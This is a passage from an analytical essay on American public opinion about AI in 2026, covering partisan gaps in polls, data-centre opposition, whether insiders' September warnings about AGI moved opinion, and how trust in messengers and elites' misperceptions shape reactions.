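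| Poll | Opinion | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July | AI will affect the country negatively over ten years | 41% | 36% | 5 |
| Lange and Rozen, June | Worried that AI will take a job in the household | 61% | 47% | 14 |
| ABC, in The Pulse of NH, October | AI is bad for society | 63% | 47% | 16 |
| Reuters, October | Support stricter government regulation | 80% | 61% | 19 |

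The gaps are larger in the October polls, which could mean that voters have started to follow their leaders. But the choice of question could also explain much of the increase, since the two summer polls already differ by nine points. These results don't include the parties' answers to the same question before and after the September warnings, so they can't show whether the parties are moving apart.

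Data centres offer a better test of whether Republicans follow Trump, because he has supported building them throughout his second term and pollsters have repeated their questions. Pew Research Center's *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative* (2026) compares a January survey with one of 10,548 adults conducted between 20 July and 9 August. Despite Trump's support, the share of Republicans who called data centres mostly bad for the environment rose from 31% to 47%, a larger increase than among Democrats (50% to 62%).

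Republican voters could have taken their opposition to data centres from other party leaders, but Greg Abbott, the governor of Texas, was probably following voters as much as leading them. He had supported more data centres before he imposed a statewide moratorium in August. By then, more than half of Pew's survey period had passed, and Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply, Annenberg survey finds* (2026) had already found, in a survey that ended on 19 July, that 54% of Republicans opposed new data centres in their area.

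This is weaker evidence against Zaller's theory than it seems. People can judge data centres without politicians' guidance because they can hear the fans and read their own electricity bills, but nobody has experienced AGI. Experience does seem to matter for opinions of today's AI. In the Annenberg survey, 54% of people who had never used AI expected its effect on the country to be negative, compared with 29% of frequent users, though some of that difference must come from people who avoid AI because they dislike it. Voters have little to go on about superintelligence besides what other people say, so cues from leaders ought to matter more.

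### Whether the September warnings moved the public

Most Americans heard the unusually strong warnings about AGI that came from inside Anthropic and OpenAI in September 2026. A Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September found that 69% had followed the news of AI companies calling for a slowdown. According to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, 39% thought AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% in August and the highest share since Reuters/Ipsos first asked in March.

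Three points could easily be chance. When a random sample of n people gives a share p, the standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error, is

√(p × (1 − p) / n)

The September poll had 1,277 respondents, so its standard error is √(0.39 × 0.61 / 1,277), or about 1.4 points. The August sample size is less certain, because Ipsos (2026) ran several polls for Reuters around that time and the report of the 36% gives only the month. If the figure came from the poll of 21 to 24 August, which had 1,215 respondents, its standard error is also about 1.4 points. If it came from the poll of 29 July to 3 August, which had 4,505, the standard error is about 0.7 points.

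The standard error of the change is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors, and multiplying it by 1.96 gives the usual 95% margin. If the 36% came from the smaller poll, that margin is about 3.8 points. If it came from the larger one, it is about 3.1 points, allowing for the way Ipsos weights its answers. A three-point rise is within the margin in both cases, though only just in the second.

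Opinion may still have changed, since the same arithmetic is consistent with a true rise of six points. The record high is weak evidence of a rise, because one month's reading would have been the highest even if opinion had been flat since March.

Quinnipiac's results also suggest that any change was small. In its late September poll, 53% of Americans said AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, and 34% said it would do more good. Quinnipiac called this little changed from March. The question is a poor test of the warnings' effect, though, because it was about daily life and the warnings were about extinction.

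In October, Reuters reported that 62% of voters said AI could get out of control and risk the future of humankind, roughly the same share as in August 2025. In May 2023, 61% of Americans thought AI could threaten civilisation (Reuters, *AI threatens humanity's future, 61% of Americans say*, 2023). The 2023 question was worded differently and put to all adults, not just voters, but the share has barely moved in three years, even as AI went from writing school essays to breaking into companies.

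A question about what AI *could* do may miss changes in how likely people think an outcome is. Someone who thought extinction was a remote possibility in 2025 and likely in October 2026 would have answered yes both times.

Opinion of AI had been getting worse on some measures before September. The share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026 (Gallup, 2026). The share who expected more harm than good from AI in education rose from 54% in April 2025 to 64% in March 2026 (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026). Anyone who compared an autumn poll with one from the year before could easily attribute to the insiders a decline that had already begun.

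These widely reported warnings may have changed so little because many people already believed them. Trump's rebuttal may also have reassured some Republicans while the warnings alarmed some Democrats, and these opposite shifts would offset each other in the national average. The warnings could still have affected what people want done. In the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% said slowing AI development would be a good thing and 13% a bad thing, but the report gives no earlier figure for comparison.

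### Believing people one doesn't trust

The warnings came partly from people whom the public distrusts. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none at all, while 3% trusted them a lot. Businesses in general did little better. Gallup found that 27% of Americans trusted them to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025.

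Americans trust scientists much more than the federal government. In 2024 Pew surveys, about three quarters had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists to act in the public interest, while only about one in five trusted the federal government to do what is right most of the time. The questions differ too much for a precise ranking, and confidence in scientists in general may not extend to AI researchers. When Zhang and Dafoe asked Americans in 2018 whom they trusted to develop AI, university researchers and the US military ranked highest, but only about half of respondents had confidence in each.

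Americans also doubt the government's handling of AI in particular. In the October Reuters/Ipsos poll, 57% of voters said the Trump administration was not taking the risks seriously enough, and 54% said so of Congress. Yet 86% of adults in Quinnipiac's poll supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. People can distrust both AI companies and the government and still want the companies held to outside standards.

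People who distrust an AI company's leaders may still believe its warnings about its own product. One explanation is that distrusting someone usually means expecting them to say whatever suits them, and such a warning seems to go against the company's interests. Nearly everyone would believe a tobacco company that admitted its cigarettes cause cancer, including people who would not believe it if it called them safe. This explanation is weaker if the warning also helps the company, for example by impressing investors.

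Bannon and Sanders both took AI companies' warnings as a reason to trust the companies less. In a single speech, Bannon accused the companies of trying to "cover up the danger" of their products and of exploiting public alarm to build a "cartel", according to Scripps News. Both charges could be true if the danger is greater than the companies admit and the rules they propose would mainly keep out competitors. Sanders argued that if the companies' leaders admit they are losing control of the technology, society should not let them continue, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

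A simpler explanation is that most people never got their fear from the companies. In 2023, long before the insiders spoke up in 2026, about 60% already thought AI could threaten humanity. On this account, the warnings repeated what people already thought, and their low opinion of executives had little to do with their reaction. The flat trend fits this explanation better than the idea that people took the warnings as a confession, which would predict a jump in September.

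An experiment could separate these explanations by giving people the same warning from different speakers, such as a chief executive, a researcher who has resigned, a university professor and a senator from each party. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments on extinction warnings varied what people read about AI but not who said it.

Studies of other subjects show how strongly a messenger can influence people's views. In *Does Party Trump Ideology?* (2019), the political scientists Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope told some Americans that Trump supported a policy, and varied whether the policy was liberal or conservative. Republicans became more supportive of the policy in both cases, especially those who knew little about politics. If that holds for AGI, a firm statement from Trump in either direction could move many Republicans. But people whose electricity bills are rising have a reason to resist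 his influence, which Barber and Pope's respondents mostly lacked.

### What the groups believe about one another

Each group's beliefs about what the others think can also affect how it responds to them. O'Donovan and colleagues found that the view that the public worries too much about AI's risks was more common among company researchers, but this view is hard to assess because the statement didn't specify which risks. Researchers and the British public picked the same three leading harms, which suggests that company researchers object more to how much the public worries than to what it worries about. A company researcher who thinks the public is overreacting may see outside pressure for safety rules as a communication problem and respond with reassurance, which is unlikely to work because most people distrust the industry's leaders.

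Technical people can also judge public opinion correctly. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 because he thought it was behaving irresponsibly, told Reuters that competition with China was not "top of mind for most Americans". In the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% said it was more important for the United States to develop AI safely than to stay ahead of other countries, and 23% said the opposite.

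Politicians often misjudge what voters think. For *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites* (2018), David Broockman and Christopher Skovron asked American politicians, many of them candidates for state legislatures, what share of their constituents supported various policies, then compared the guesses with estimates of actual opinion. Politicians of both parties overestimated how conservative their constituents were, and Republicans made the larger errors. One likely reason is that conservative constituents were more likely to contact them.

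Researchers have since disputed how general this pattern is. Jean-Benoit Pilet and colleagues found a similar conservative tilt in how politicians in Belgium, Canada, Germany and Switzerland perceived public opinion. But in *The People Think What I Think* (2024), Alexander Furnas and Timothy LaPira found errors in both directions among unelected American elites, such as civil servants and lobbyists. These elites tended to assume that the public shared their opinions, whatever those were.

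The two accounts lead to different predictions about AGI. If politicians' guesses about public opinion lean conservative, they will probably underestimate support for regulating AI. If officials project their own views, those who want to race China will think voters do too, while those who fear losing control of AI will overestimate how much voters care about that risk. National security practitioners, many of whom work on AI every day, are at real risk of projecting their views. Either prediction would be easy to test, because pollsters have already measured the public's answers and need only ask officials to guess them.

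Johnson may understand voters quite well when he resists a moratorium and puts off dealing with superintelligence. In the week he warned against a moratorium, the House was preparing to vote on a bill to protect households from higher electricity costs caused by data centres, which NPR described as a nod to voters' anxiety. Voters had made their anger about electricity prices plain, and few of them rank AI among their main concerns.
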